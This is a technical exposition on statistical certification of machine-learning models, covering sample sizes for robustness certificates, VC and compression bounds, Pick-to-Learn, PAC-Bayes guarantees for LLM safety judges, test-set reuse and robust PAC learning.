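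If the sample is an ε-net and contains no counterexample to a pair, then fewer than a fraction ε of new images are counterexamples to it. This could hold simply because hardly any images reach the confidence κ, even if those that do have robustness below ρ. Blohm and colleagues therefore sort the confidences from the same sample and apply a binomial tail bound to show that at least a fraction p_min of images reach κ. Among images with confidence of at least κ, the share with robustness below ρ is then less than ε/p_min.

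The stricter experiments set ε to 10⁻⁴, p_min to 0.01 and δ to 0.01, with δ split equally between the ε-net and the bound on confidence. With a risk of 0.005 and d = 2, the ε-net condition requires 989,534 images. Dividing ε by p_min then limits the share of confident predictions that fall short to less than 1 per cent. This limit is pessimistic at low thresholds. If half of all images reach κ, dividing ε by one half instead gives 0.02 per cent, although the tester would need a separate bound on that proportion.

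For one pair fixed in advance, the zero-failure formula gives 52,981 images at the same ε and the same risk of 0.005. Certifying the whole family takes about 19 times as many, for two reasons. Allowing for all possible subsets raises the logarithmic term from 5.3 to 34.3, a factor of 6.5. The double-sample argument adds a further factor of 2/ln 2, about 2.9, because it uses only half the expected number of hits and a coin toss for each.

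Much of this factor comes from the general-purpose proof. For quadrants, the tester can count the possible cases directly. Any quadrant without sampled points fits inside a largest empty quadrant, whose two edges are set by at most two sampled points, much as support constraints determine the solution of a scenario program. There are about N²/2 pairs of points. If a pair's quadrant has probability ε or more, the chance that the other N − 2 points all miss it is at most (1 − ε)^(N−2). Requiring N²/2 × (1 − ε)^(N−2) ≤ 0.005 gives about 298,000 images.

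A tester who doesn't need every confidence threshold can use even fewer images. For a fixed κ, the lowest robustness among the sampled images that reach κ is an order statistic, so Wilks's argument covers every ρ up to that value without requiring more images. With 100 confidence levels chosen in advance, the union bound then gives a sample size of about 99,000 images. For a confidence between two levels, the result for the lower level still bounds the share of counterexamples.

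| What the sample certifies (ε = 10⁻⁴, risk 0.005) | Images needed |
|---|---|
| One pair (ρ, κ) fixed in advance | 52,981 |
| 100 confidence levels fixed in advance, with any ρ | about 99,000 |
| Every pair, by counting quadrants directly | about 298,000 |
| Every pair, by the ε-net condition | 989,534 |
| Every pair, separately for each of ten predicted labels, by the ε-net condition | about 1,060,000 |
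| Every pair combined with a third threshold (d = 3), by the ε-net condition | about 1,440,000 |

The last two rows show that once the sample is large enough for a uniform guarantee, adding further detail requires few extra samples. Blohm and colleagues plan to add the predicted class as a property. The conditional claim would still need enough confident images in each class.

### Reading the result as a staircase

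Blohm and colleagues build a function M from the finished sample. M(κ) is the lowest robustness among the sampled images with confidence of at least κ. Suppose the least robust sampled image has a robustness of 0.01, and the least robust of those with confidence of at least 0.9 has 0.03. Then M is 0.01 at low confidence and 0.03 at 0.9. The graph of M rises in steps, and no quadrant beneath it contains a sampled point. A single image with high confidence and low robustness can keep M low over a wide range of confidences.

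For a new image, the program reads off the confidence and returns M as a lower bound on the robustness. The chance that this bound is too high is at most the number of steps times ε, rather than ε, because the area under the staircase is made up of one quadrant per step. In the experiments the staircase had 3 to 60 steps, so at ε = 10⁻⁴ the chance is at most 0.6 per cent. Rounding the robustness values down reduces the number of steps but also slightly lowers the bounds.

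This lower bound holds with high probability for a new image drawn at random, although Blohm and colleagues describe it as a high-probability bound for each point in the input space. It gives no guarantee for an image that someone picks because it is fragile.

### The experiments

They trained 40 networks, ten for each of four designs. Two designs classified handwritten digits and two classified small colour photographs, and the largest had about 9.5 million parameters. Half the networks received adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images, and the rest received standard training. In 230 trials, they built the staircase from one set of images and compared it with 10,000 test images.

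Each trial had to pass two checks. The share of confident test images below M(κ) had to stay within ε/p_min for every κ up to the highest certified one, and the number of test images under the staircase had to stay within the limit for a staircase with that many steps. By the paper's count, 211 of the 230 trials were consistent with the guarantee.

The 19 others came from four groups of trials:

| Networks and oracle | Inconsistent trials |
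|---|---|
| Small digit network, adversarial training, attack | 6 of 25 |
| Larger digit network, adversarial training, formal bounds | 2 of 15 |
| Smaller photograph network, standard training, attack | 8 of 25 |
| Larger photograph network, adversarial training, attack | 3 of 25 |

Blohm and colleagues mention ordinary variation in their estimates and suggest that the sampled images sometimes differed from the test images. Five of the six failures for the small digit network came from a single split of the data, and they saw a similar pattern with the smaller photograph network. Without both groups, 5 failures remain in 180 trials (2.8 per cent), which they consider close to the δ of 1 per cent. That comparison is generous, because they excluded the groups after seeing the results and the trials share networks and images.

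Two of the remaining five may not be failures. For the larger digit network, ε was 0.0025, so the paper's formula allows 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25 test images per step of the staircase, but the paper uses a limit of 10. The worst trial had 44 images under a staircase of three or four steps, which exceeds the paper's total limit of 30 or 40 but is well within the correct limit of at least 75.

The first check is also very noisy at the highest confidence. As few as about 130 of the 10,000 test images may lie above the last certified threshold, so two fragile images are enough to push the estimate over 1 per cent. The worst estimate in any trial was 1.7 per cent. An estimate over 1 per cent doesn't prove that the certificate was false, and a pass is weak evidence that it was true.

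The sampling deserves more scrutiny than the 19 trials. To reach 989,534 images, Blohm and colleagues drew repeatedly from a held-out fifth of the training data and added Gaussian noise to each draw. For the colour photographs, this means about 99 noisy copies of each of 10,000 originals. The draws are independent for the distribution "one of these 10,000 photographs, plus noise", so the certificate is valid for that distribution. It does not extend to new photographs, for the same reason that 100 images with 1,000 perturbations each are not 100,000 independent draws. With one noisy copy of each original, the ε-net condition would give an ε of 0.0072, and the conditional limit would be 72 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Even counting quadrants directly would give a limit of 23 per cent. Blohm and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling only approximates the true distribution and that this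 may weaken the guarantee, and they prove a version of the theorem for a changed distribution.

On a desktop computer, the attack took less than half a minute for all 989,534 images on the smallest network and about five hours on the adversarially trained version of the largest. The formal oracle took about four hours for only 31,635 images on the larger digit network.

### When the oracle is an attack

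These trials use PGD, an attack that changes an image in small steps that push the network towards another label. For the colour photographs, it took up to 500 steps, and the reported distance is to the first image it found with a different label. A closer one may exist, so this distance is only an upper bound on the true robustness.

The certificate therefore covers only the label changes that PGD finds with these settings. A stronger attack could change the labels of far more than 1 per cent of confident images. A larger sample would not reveal this, because every additional image would go through the same attack. The results may overstate robustness most for networks trained to withstand similar attacks.

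If the tester knew that PGD finds a label change for at least a fraction t of the confident images that have one within ρ, she could divide the certified limit by t, as with an imperfect judge. To estimate t, she needs images known to be fragile whether or not PGD succeeds on them, and identifying them requires an exact verifier. Blohm and colleagues tried one, Marabou, but left it out of the repeated trials because it was too slow.

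The formal oracle, auto_LiRPA, may underestimate the true radius but never overestimates it. Its certificate therefore holds for the true robustness, though the staircase will be close to zero if the oracle greatly underestimates the radii. Running both oracles on the same images would place the true staircase for that sample between the two results. A large gap would show that at least one oracle is far off. If PGD reports a low radius, the true radius is also low, because the attack has found an image within that distance that changes the label.

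Blohm and colleagues require only that the label stay the same, so neither oracle checks whether it is correct. Gourdeau compares two definitions of robustness that both refer to the true label. The first requires the classifier to label the original image correctly and to keep that label nearby. The second requires the classifier to be correct throughout the neighbourhood.

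## Certifying a model on the data that trained it

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs until it labels every one correctly. If the developer had fixed the classifier before randomly sampling the photographs, this perfect score would certify an error rate below 0.006 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But because the classifier was trained on these photographs, the score certifies nothing about how it will label new ones. A program that stores the 50,000 photographs with their labels and guesses on all others would get the same score, yet with ten equally common classes it would mislabel 90 per cent of new photographs.

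The zero-failure formula bounds the chance that one given bad model passes N draws, but training searches a vast collection of models for one that passes. By the union bound, if training can end in any of M models, the chance that some model with an error rate v above ε passes all N draws is at most M(1 − ε)^N. A network with 272,000 weights of 32 bits each can take 2 to the power 8.7 million different forms, so certifying even an error rate below one half would take about 8.7 million photographs. A useful guarantee from the training data needs a better account of which models the training procedure could have produced.

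### Networks that can fit any labels

VC dimension measures a family by the labellings it can produce rather than by how many members it has. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2019), Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues studied networks of piecewise-linear units, such as the common ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. They proved that a network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order WL log W. They also constructed networks that reach order WL log(W/L), so no general bound can be much lower.

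ResNet20 is a 20-layer image network with about 272,000 weights. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a cat?", the estimate WL log W puts its VC dimension d at about 68 million, taking natural logarithms and a constant of 1. The CIFAR-10 training set has only N = 50,000 photographs, so d is far larger than 2N. Sauer's lemma then allows all 2^(2N) subsets of the double sample, and the bound from the double-sample proof becomes 2^(2N) × 2^(−εN/2). This is above 1 for every possible ε, so the bound guarantees nothing. A smaller constant would hardly help, because with 50,000 photographs the ε-net condition can certify an error rate below one half only if d is at most about 750. With d at 68 million, certifying an error rate below 10 per cent would take about 50 billion photographs, yet ResNet20 mislabels only about 9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images.

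Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that better constants could not close this gap. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they gave the CIFAR-10 training photographs random labels and trained standard networks on them with the usual settings. The networks still reproduced nearly all the labels, although random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new photographs. Any bound that depends only on the number of training errors, the sample size and the family of networks therefore gives the same figure for real and random labels. That figure must be at least 0.9, because the bound has to hold for random labels, where the true error rate is 90 per cent. *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (2024) cites these experiments as evidence that classical methods miss the effective complexity of deep networks.

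One response is to count only the networks that training finds on real data, all of which have low error rates. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that uniform convergence can fail even for this small family. In their simplest example, each input consists of a signal, which determines its label, and high-dimensional noise. Training adds the noise of every training input to the weights, with a sign that depends on the label. The noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to this sum, so the classifier rarely makes a mistake. But if the noise in every training input is reversed, the classifier mislabels all of them. The reversed set is as likely a sample as the original, so a uniform bound has to cover this combination of classifier and sample. The bound must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1 between the observed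 and true error rates, even though the true error rate is nearly 0.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 that one can still apply uniform convergence to a substitute classifier with the harmful noise averaged out, as long as one also bounds the difference between the substitute and the original. In 2021, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues considered only predictors that fit the training data perfectly and obtained informative uniform bounds for linear regression with Gaussian data. These replies weaken the claim that uniform convergence cannot explain why such models work, but they do not provide a certificate for a network like ResNet20.

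### Models that depend on a few examples

Some learning procedures produce a model that depends on only a small part of the training data. A support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, would produce the same classifier if trained on only the few examples that determine the margin. A subset that yields the same model as the full data is called a compression set, and it plays the same role as the support constraints of a scenario program.

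The older theory, which Margellos and colleagues summarise, treats the other examples as a test set. Any group of k examples determines a model without help from the remaining N − k, so those N − k examples test that model like fresh draws. There are C(N, k) possible groups. The chance that any of them produces a model with v above ε that passes all the other examples is at most

C(N, k) × (1 − ε)^(N−k).

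Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, obtained a much smaller bound for procedures with a property they call preference. If such a procedure selects a set T from the data, it must still select T after any of the examples outside T are deleted. Different groups then cannot all be the compression set of the same sample, so adding up their risks separately makes the bound larger than necessary. The result is the wait-and-judge formula of the scenario approach, where k is now the size of the compression set. It needs no assumption about the distribution, whereas earlier versions excluded certain degenerate problems.

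The formula bounds the probability that a new example changes the compression set. It also bounds the error rate if every example the model gets wrong would change the set. Suppose 47 of 500 examples form the compression set and δ is 0.035. The older bound gives an error rate of at most 30 per cent if the user splits δ equally among the possible set sizes. Campi and Garatti's bound gives about 14 per cent. As the sample grows, their bound approaches k/N, the fraction of examples in the compression set.

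Ordinary network training depends on nearly every example, so its compression set is practically the whole training set and the bound is close to 1.

### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, solved this problem by wrapping the training procedure in a loop:

1. Start with an initial model and an empty set T.
2. Run the current model on every example outside T and find the one with the largest loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example.
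3. If the model is right even on that example, stop and return the model and T.
4. Otherwise, move the example into T, train the model on T alone and go back to step 2.

Deleting an example that the loop never picked changes nothing, because at every step another example had a larger loss. The procedure therefore has the preference property, with T as the compression set. Adding an example that the final model gets wrong would change T, because the loop could not stop at that model. The loop can use any training method that always produces the same model from the same ordered list of examples. The initial model must not depend on the examples that support the certificate, so a user who wants a good initial model has to train it on separate data.

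Paccagnan and colleagues tested the algorithm on handwritten digits, using a network of about 1.2 million weights that decides whether a digit is below 5. They drew 60 separate training sets of 1,000 digits each and compared Pick-to-Learn with a held-out test set and with a PAC-Bayes bound, which gets looser as the trained model moves further from a starting guess. Each method used part of its 1,000 digits for preliminary training. The table shows the split that gave each method its best average bound, at δ = 0.035.

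| Method | Digits for preliminary training | Certified error rate | Error rate on 10,000 new digits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 500 | 14.3 per cent | 7.2 per cent | 2 min 1 s |
| Held-out test set | 700 | 12.9 per cent | 7.9 per cent | 5 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 600 | 17.7 per cent | 8.8 per cent | 4 min 1 s |

Pick-to-Learn produced the best classifier, which was as good as one trained on all 1,000 digits, regardless of how many were used to train the initial model. The held-out test set gave the best certificate. By the theorem's formula, a Pick-to-Learn bound of 14.3 per cent corresponds to a compression set of about 47 of the remaining 500 digits.

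In a second experiment, a small network had to predict a noisy curve to within 0.1, given 200 examples. Pick-to-Learn certified a failure rate of at most 17.2 per cent, and the actual rate was 6.4 per cent. For ordinary training certified with a test set, the figures were 25.0 and 17.3 per cent. The comparison favours Pick-to-Learn because its loop kept adding examples that the network missed by more than 0.1, which is the criterion for failure, whereas ordinary training minimised a general measure of error. Paccagnan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain much of the difference.

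The loop stops only when the model is right on every remaining example, so mislabelled examples tend to end up in the compression set. In *Sample Compression Unleashed*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025) prove bounds that allow errors on the remaining examples and work for losses other than right or wrong. Their bounds do not depend on the number of weights, so they can certify models as large as DistilBERT, a compact language model. The drawback is that the bounds split δ among all possible compression sets, as the older theory does. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) builds on this work to certify networks that learn a series of tasks.

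### How far compression bounds can go

In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) prove that no bound that assumes only preference can be better than Campi and Garatti's. For any N and δ, they construct a preferent procedure for which the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ.

Their samples are random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest. The procedure compares the smallest with a first threshold, the next with a second and so on. It keeps each number that is below its threshold and stops at the first that is not. When it stops early after keeping k numbers, a new number changes the selection if it falls below the next threshold, which is just above the theorem's bound for k. The probability of a change therefore exceeds the bound after every early stop, and the thresholds make the total probability of an early stop almost exactly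 δ. Otherwise, the procedure keeps every number and the bound is 1.

This result leaves room for better bounds on particular procedures, and Pick-to-Learn has properties that the constructed example may lack. Its certificate also covers more than errors, because a new example that the final model gets right can still change T if it had the largest loss at an earlier step. On the digits, the certified rate was about twice the actual error rate, and Paccagnan and colleagues attribute the excess almost entirely to the difference between changing T and causing an error. They used a version of the formula that also gives a lower bound. The one-sided version would reduce the certified rate slightly, from 14.3 per cent to about 14.0.

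### Charging for the length of the description

Another way to allow for the search is to give some models a larger share of δ than others before seeing the data. PAC-Bayes theory does this with a prior, which is a probability distribution over models. In its general form, the theory certifies a random choice among models. For a single model, it amounts to a union bound with unequal shares.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, base the shares on the length of a computer file. A model that a program can rebuild from ℓ bits gets a share of about 2^(−ℓ). With r̂ for the error rate on the training data and r for the true one, the certificate is the largest r that satisfies

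kl(r̂, r) ≤ (ℓ ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2N))/δ)) / N,

where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. When r̂ is 0, the left side is −ln(1 − r), and the formula is almost the earlier union bound with 2^ℓ in place of M.

The models are language models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. Describing all their weights would take billions of bits, so Lamb and colleagues start from existing judges, treat them as fixed, and describe only the change that training makes. The usual method for such changes, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), produces files of 0.8 million to 28 million bits on their largest data set. Their variant, LoRA-GT, trains one to four numbers per layer and rounds them to a few bits. For Llama Guard 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the smallest version needs 64 bits for these numbers and 16 for a common scale. Bookkeeping brings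 the total to roughly 100 bits, which makes the right side of the formula about 0.1 for 792 examples at δ = 0.05.

They certified five judges on each of four data sets. The ranges run from the best judge to the worst.

| Data set | Training examples | Certified error rate, LoRA-GT | Test error rate, LoRA-GT | Test error rate, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5 per cent | 14.3–20.4 per cent | 8.7–11.2 per cent |
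| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5 per cent | 13.4–20.2 per cent | 8.0–11.6 per cent |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2 per cent | 13.9–28.2 per cent | 10.6–11.8 per cent |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6 per cent | 16.2–21.3 per cent | 14.0–14.6 per cent |

Every reported error bound for ordinary LoRA was 100 per cent. The LoRA-GT bounds on BeaverTails are impressively close to the test results, but on Egida, a collection of attempts to trick models into unsafe answers, a certified error rate of 36 per cent gives little assurance, since a coin toss would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The certified judges also made between 1.3 and 2 times as many errors on Egida as the ordinary ones, although Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight. A company that chose LoRA-GT for its certificate would therefore often deploy the less accurate judge.

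The certificate holds only if the examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the judge will be used. The model whose answers it judges, that model's settings and system prompt, and the mix of users' prompts must stay the same. The original judge must not depend on the sample. Lamb and colleagues are not aware that the original judge's training data included these benchmarks, which is weaker than knowing that it did not. The file must also contain every choice anyone made using the sample. Recording which of K configurations they chose takes log₂ K bits, so even a thousand configurations add only about 10 bits.

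### Holding out a test set

A developer can avoid this theory by setting some examples aside before training and applying the Clopper–Pearson bound to the model's errors on them. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", which introduced ResNet20, reported that the network had an error rate of 8.75 per cent on the 10,000 photographs in the standard CIFAR-10 test set. A tester who found 875 errors in 10,000 fresh photographs could certify, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate of at most about 9.2 per cent, whereas the VC bound for the same network is vacuous.

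Examples set aside for certification cannot be used for training, which can make the model less accurate. In the digit experiment, the held-out method had only 700 digits for training and its error rate was 7.9 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for Pick-to-Learn. A developer with a million examples can easily set aside the 299 needed to certify 1 per cent at δ = 0.05, but one with a thousand may be unable to spare them. If a developer later retrains on all the data to recover the lost accuracy, the new model has no certificate.

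Even with small data sets, holding out a test set often gives the better bound. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with held-out bounds across different train-test splits. The held-out bound became better once they set aside about 10 per cent of the examples in Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1 per cent in Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 percentage points of each other.

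For Egida, 10 per cent is 79 examples. If an ordinary LoRA judge trained on the other 713 made 8 errors on those 79, the Clopper–Pearson bound on its error rate would be 17.6 per cent, about half the best PAC-Bayes certificate. The judge would probably be more accurate too. Lamb and colleagues object that held-out bounds do not explain why a model generalises. That matters to a researcher, but an auditor only needs the error rate. The case for certifying on training data is strongest when even a few dozen examples are too valuable to set aside.

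### Using the same test set again

A test set is valid only for a model that was trained and chosen without it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a classifier, tests each on the same 299 examples and ships one that makes no errors. If every version has an error rate just above 1 per cent and their errors are independent, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Versions of one classifier usually fail on similar examples, which lowers the risk, but the developer rarely knows by how much.

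The correction adds relatively few examples if the developer makes all the versions without seeing any test results. By the union bound, testing 100 versions takes 757 examples, compared with 299 for one. The same correction applies to choosing training settings. In the curve-fitting experiment, Paccagnan and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for the held-out method and kept those with the best bound. A user who did this on a single data set would have to divide δ by six.

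Usually, though, the developer tests one version, learns the result and then builds the next. The number of test examples needed then depends on how much the tester reveals. Suppose the developer builds at most ten versions, stopping at the first pass, and the tester says only "passed" or "failed". The developer builds the tenth version only if the first nine fail, so the test examples affect whether it is built but not how. This leaves only ten possible models, and the same 528 examples are enough to test them all at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Drawing fresh examples for each version would take up to 5,280, because the risks of the ten attempts still add up and each test would still need 528.

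If the tester also reports the number of failures each time, the developer can respond differently to every count, and the number of possible tenth versions grows to about N⁹. A guarantee that covers all of them takes about 8,400 examples. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed limiting such leaks by adding noise to the answers and by reporting little when the training data give a similar answer.

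Repairing individual failures weakens the guarantee even more. Suppose a classifier fails on 5 of 1,000 test examples, which gives an upper bound of 1.05 per cent on its failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. The developer studies the five failures and retrains, and the new version passes all 1,000. The usual bound for zero failures would be 0.3 per cent, but it doesn't apply because the developer built the new version to pass those five examples. If nothing else about the test set influenced the repair, the five examples form a compression set, and Campi and Garatti's formula with k = 5 gives a bound of 1.4 per cent.

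So the repaired classifier may be better than the original, but its certificate is weaker. The old examples cannot show whether the repair fixed a general fault or only those five cases. Each further round of repair adds the new failures to the compression set and weakens the bound again. If the classifier made no errors on 1,000 fresh examples, that would support the 0.3 per cent bound, and the developer could then move the old test set into the training data.

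Reuse can do less harm in practice than these worst cases allow. After researchers had tuned models on the CIFAR-10 test set for years, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new one in 2019 (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause of the drop. This supports using an old test set to rank models, but not to certify a particular error rate, which would have been wrong by several points on the new photographs.

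## How many examples it takes to learn a robust classifier

A classifier with a low certified error rate on new photographs may still fail when someone deliberately alters those photographs. To measure this kind of failure, let U(x) be the perturbation set of an input x, such as every image within distance ρ of it. The robust error of a classifier h is

R(h) = Pr(h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x)),

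where (x, y) is a random input with its correct label. A single bad perturbation makes the whole example count as an error. The attacker can change inputs only after training, so the training examples are clean.

In robust PAC learning, the developer's goal is to obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose robust error is at most ε above the lowest robust error in a chosen family, such as all networks with one architecture. If some member of the family has a robust error of 0, the classifier's robust error must be at most ε. The theory below concerns how many training examples this takes. It covers yes-or-no labels and assumes that the developer knows U.

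The natural procedure is to choose the classifier in the family that makes the fewest robust errors on the training set. Learning theorists call this robust empirical risk minimisation, and the chosen classifier is a robust minimiser. Adversarial training approximates this procedure by running an attack on each training image and fitting the network to the altered images.

### Why a finite VC dimension is not enough

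If a family of classifiers has finite VC dimension d, a classifier from it that makes no ordinary errors on the training examples is guaranteed to do well on new inputs, because Sauer's lemma limits the number of error patterns the family can produce. The number of robust error patterns can be far larger, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) show in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, using a family with d = 1.

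Suppose three images have the correct label "yes" and perturbation sets that do not overlap. The family has one classifier for each of the eight subsets of these images. Each classifier outputs "yes" everywhere except at isolated flaws, one near each image in its subset. No two classifiers have a flaw at the same point.

This family cannot shatter two points. That would require one classifier that answers "no" at both points and another that answers "no" only at the first, so the two would share a flaw, and no two classifiers in the family do. Each classifier makes a robust error on exactly the images in its subset, so the eight classifiers produce all eight patterns of robust error on the three images. With m images and 2^m classifiers, the robust errors have VC dimension at least m, while d is still 1.

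The gap is limited if every perturbation set has at most k points. N examples then have at most Nk perturbed versions, and by Sauer's lemma the family can label these in at most (Nk)^d ways (for d of at least 2). The robust errors can therefore take all 2^N patterns only if N ≤ d log₂(Nk), so their VC dimension is at most of order d log(dk). For d = 10, this inequality limits the VC dimension to at most 174 when k = 1,000 and at most 280 when k = 1,000,000.

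A sharper form of Sauer's lemma removes the d inside the logarithm. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) uses the bound in the form d log k. The factor log k can be necessary. In the family with m images, each perturbation set contains 2^(m−1) flaws, so log₂ k is about m.

If an attacker can change each number in a photograph stored as 3,072 numbers by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, the number of perturbed versions, k, can reach 17^3,072, and log₂ k is then about 12,600. A sample size proportional to d log k would be thousands of times larger than one proportional to d.

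### Choosing a classifier outside the family

Montasser and colleagues also prove that, for some families, every learner that has to return a member of the family fails. To see why, suppose the family contains only the classifiers that have flaws near exactly m of 3m images. The target is one of these classifiers, and the training data come from the 2m images where it has no flaw. A sample of m examples includes at most m of those images. The learner must pick a classifier with m flaws and cannot tell which of the remaining images will never occur. On average, at least half of the flaws are near images that do occur, which gives a robust error of at least 1/4.

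Montasser and colleagues conclude from this kind of construction that the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine such families for all values of m into one family, which still has VC dimension 1. No learner that must choose its classifier from this combined family can learn it robustly, however many examples it gets.

Learning theorists call a learner improper if it may return a classifier outside the family. For the family with 3m images, an improper learner can succeed simply by answering "yes" everywhere. It could also take a majority vote among any three members, because no two of them are wrong at the same point.

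Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can robustly learn every family with a finite VC dimension, for any perturbation sets. Their learner uses boosting, which trains classifiers in sequence and gives more weight to the perturbed inputs that earlier ones got wrong. It then reduces the result to a majority vote of about d* classifiers, each trained on about d examples. These examples form a compression set of order d × d*, and the required sample size is of order d × d*/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the term for δ.

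Here d* is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest group of classifiers such that, for every subset of the group, some input gets the answer "yes" from exactly the classifiers in that subset. For linear classifiers, d* is about as large as d, but for some families it is 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, d* can therefore be 2,047, which would make the bound about 2,000 times larger than one proportional to d alone.

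### The same rate as ordinary learning

This exponential gap remained until 2026. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove in September that an improper learner needs only

O((d + ln(1/δ))/ε) examples if some member of the family has robust error 0, and

O((d + ln(1/δ))/ε²) examples otherwise.

The bounds hold for every perturbation map U, with constants that depend on neither U nor the family. They are optimal up to a constant factor, because ordinary learning, the special case in which U(x) contains only x, already requires this many examples.

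*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026), published slightly earlier, in August, gives a different proof of the first of these two bounds. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit that paper and describe the two results as independent. When perfect robustness is unattainable, Montasser's bound has an extra factor of order log² N, so only the September paper proves the optimal rate for that case.

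### Binomial bagging

Both papers use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, keeps or drops each training example by a coin toss, then trains a robust minimiser on the examples it kept. The exact form of the method trains one on each of the 2^N subsets of the N examples and returns the majority answer at each input.

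The proof uses a leave-one-out test. Suppose that some member of the family makes no robust errors on the N examples. The test removes one example, forms the vote from the other N − 1, and checks whether the vote makes a robust error on the removed example. It repeats this for every example, and q is the number of errors. For each error, the proof fixes one perturbation that the vote gets wrong, called the witness. The proof bounds q by 60d, however large N is.

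1. The vote without a given example has 2^(N−1) voters, and at least half of them are wrong at that example's witness. These voters make up at least a quarter of the classifiers from all 2^N subsets. The average classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q witnesses.
2. At least one classifier in 16 is wrong at q/5 or more witnesses. If fewer were, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16) × q/5, which equals q/4.
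3. The witnesses are q fixed points, so Sauer's lemma applies to them. If q is at least d, the family has at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on them. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^N / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
4. A robust minimiser is right on every perturbation of every example it trained on. All the subsets that produce this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(N−q/5) subsets do so.

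Comparing the last two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60d. For example, with d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

A new example is equally likely to be any of the N, so a vote trained on the other N − 1 examples has an average robust error of at most 60d/N. For d = 10, about 60,000 examples are enough to guarantee an average of at most 1 per cent.

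The third step requires voting. A single robust minimiser may misclassify some perturbation of almost every new input, but different minimisers can fail on different perturbations, so there is no fixed set of points on which to count patterns. The vote is wrong only at points that many minimisers misclassify, so each error has a single point as its witness. In Montasser's version of the argument, only a small fraction of the minimisers misclassify any given perturbation of a typical new input.

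Even if the robust error is low on average over training samples, it can be high for some of them. To get a guarantee with confidence 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a voting classifier from the first N/4 examples, another from the first N/4 + 1, and so on up to N − 1, and return the majority vote of these classifiers. If the majority vote makes a robust error on an example, at least half of the classifiers do too, so its robust error is at most twice their average.

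If no member of the family is perfectly robust, a minimiser may be wrong on its own training examples, so the fourth step fails. In that case, Hanneke and Shaeiri record the share of "yes" votes at each input and average these shares over votes built from initial portions of the data, ranging from the first third to the first two thirds. They use the last third to choose how large the average share must be to count as a "yes".

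### Why other results find that robustness needs more data

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. For a particular distribution, it can still need more. In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two classes of points that form Gaussian clouds in n dimensions. As Montasser and colleagues summarise the result, the number of examples needed for ordinary learning in this setting doesn't grow with n, while robust learning takes at least order √n / log n examples.

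Linear classifiers in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, so the distribution-free bound on the number of examples they need is of order n, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian clouds are an unusually easy case for ordinary learning, and requiring robustness removes part of that advantage. A developer whose data are similarly easy may need many more examples for a robust classifier than for an ordinary one.

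Experiments also show that adversarially trained networks often have much higher robust error on new images than on the training images. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite evidence that further adversarial training can make this worse. These findings don't contradict the theorem, because it applies to the vote and adversarial training returns a single network.

*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves that robust learning can take a number of examples exponential in n. The proof uses the other definition of robustness that Gourdeau discusses, under which the classifier must give the correct label of the perturbed input rather than of the original. The two definitions agree if no allowed perturbation changes the correct label, which is usually true of small changes to images.

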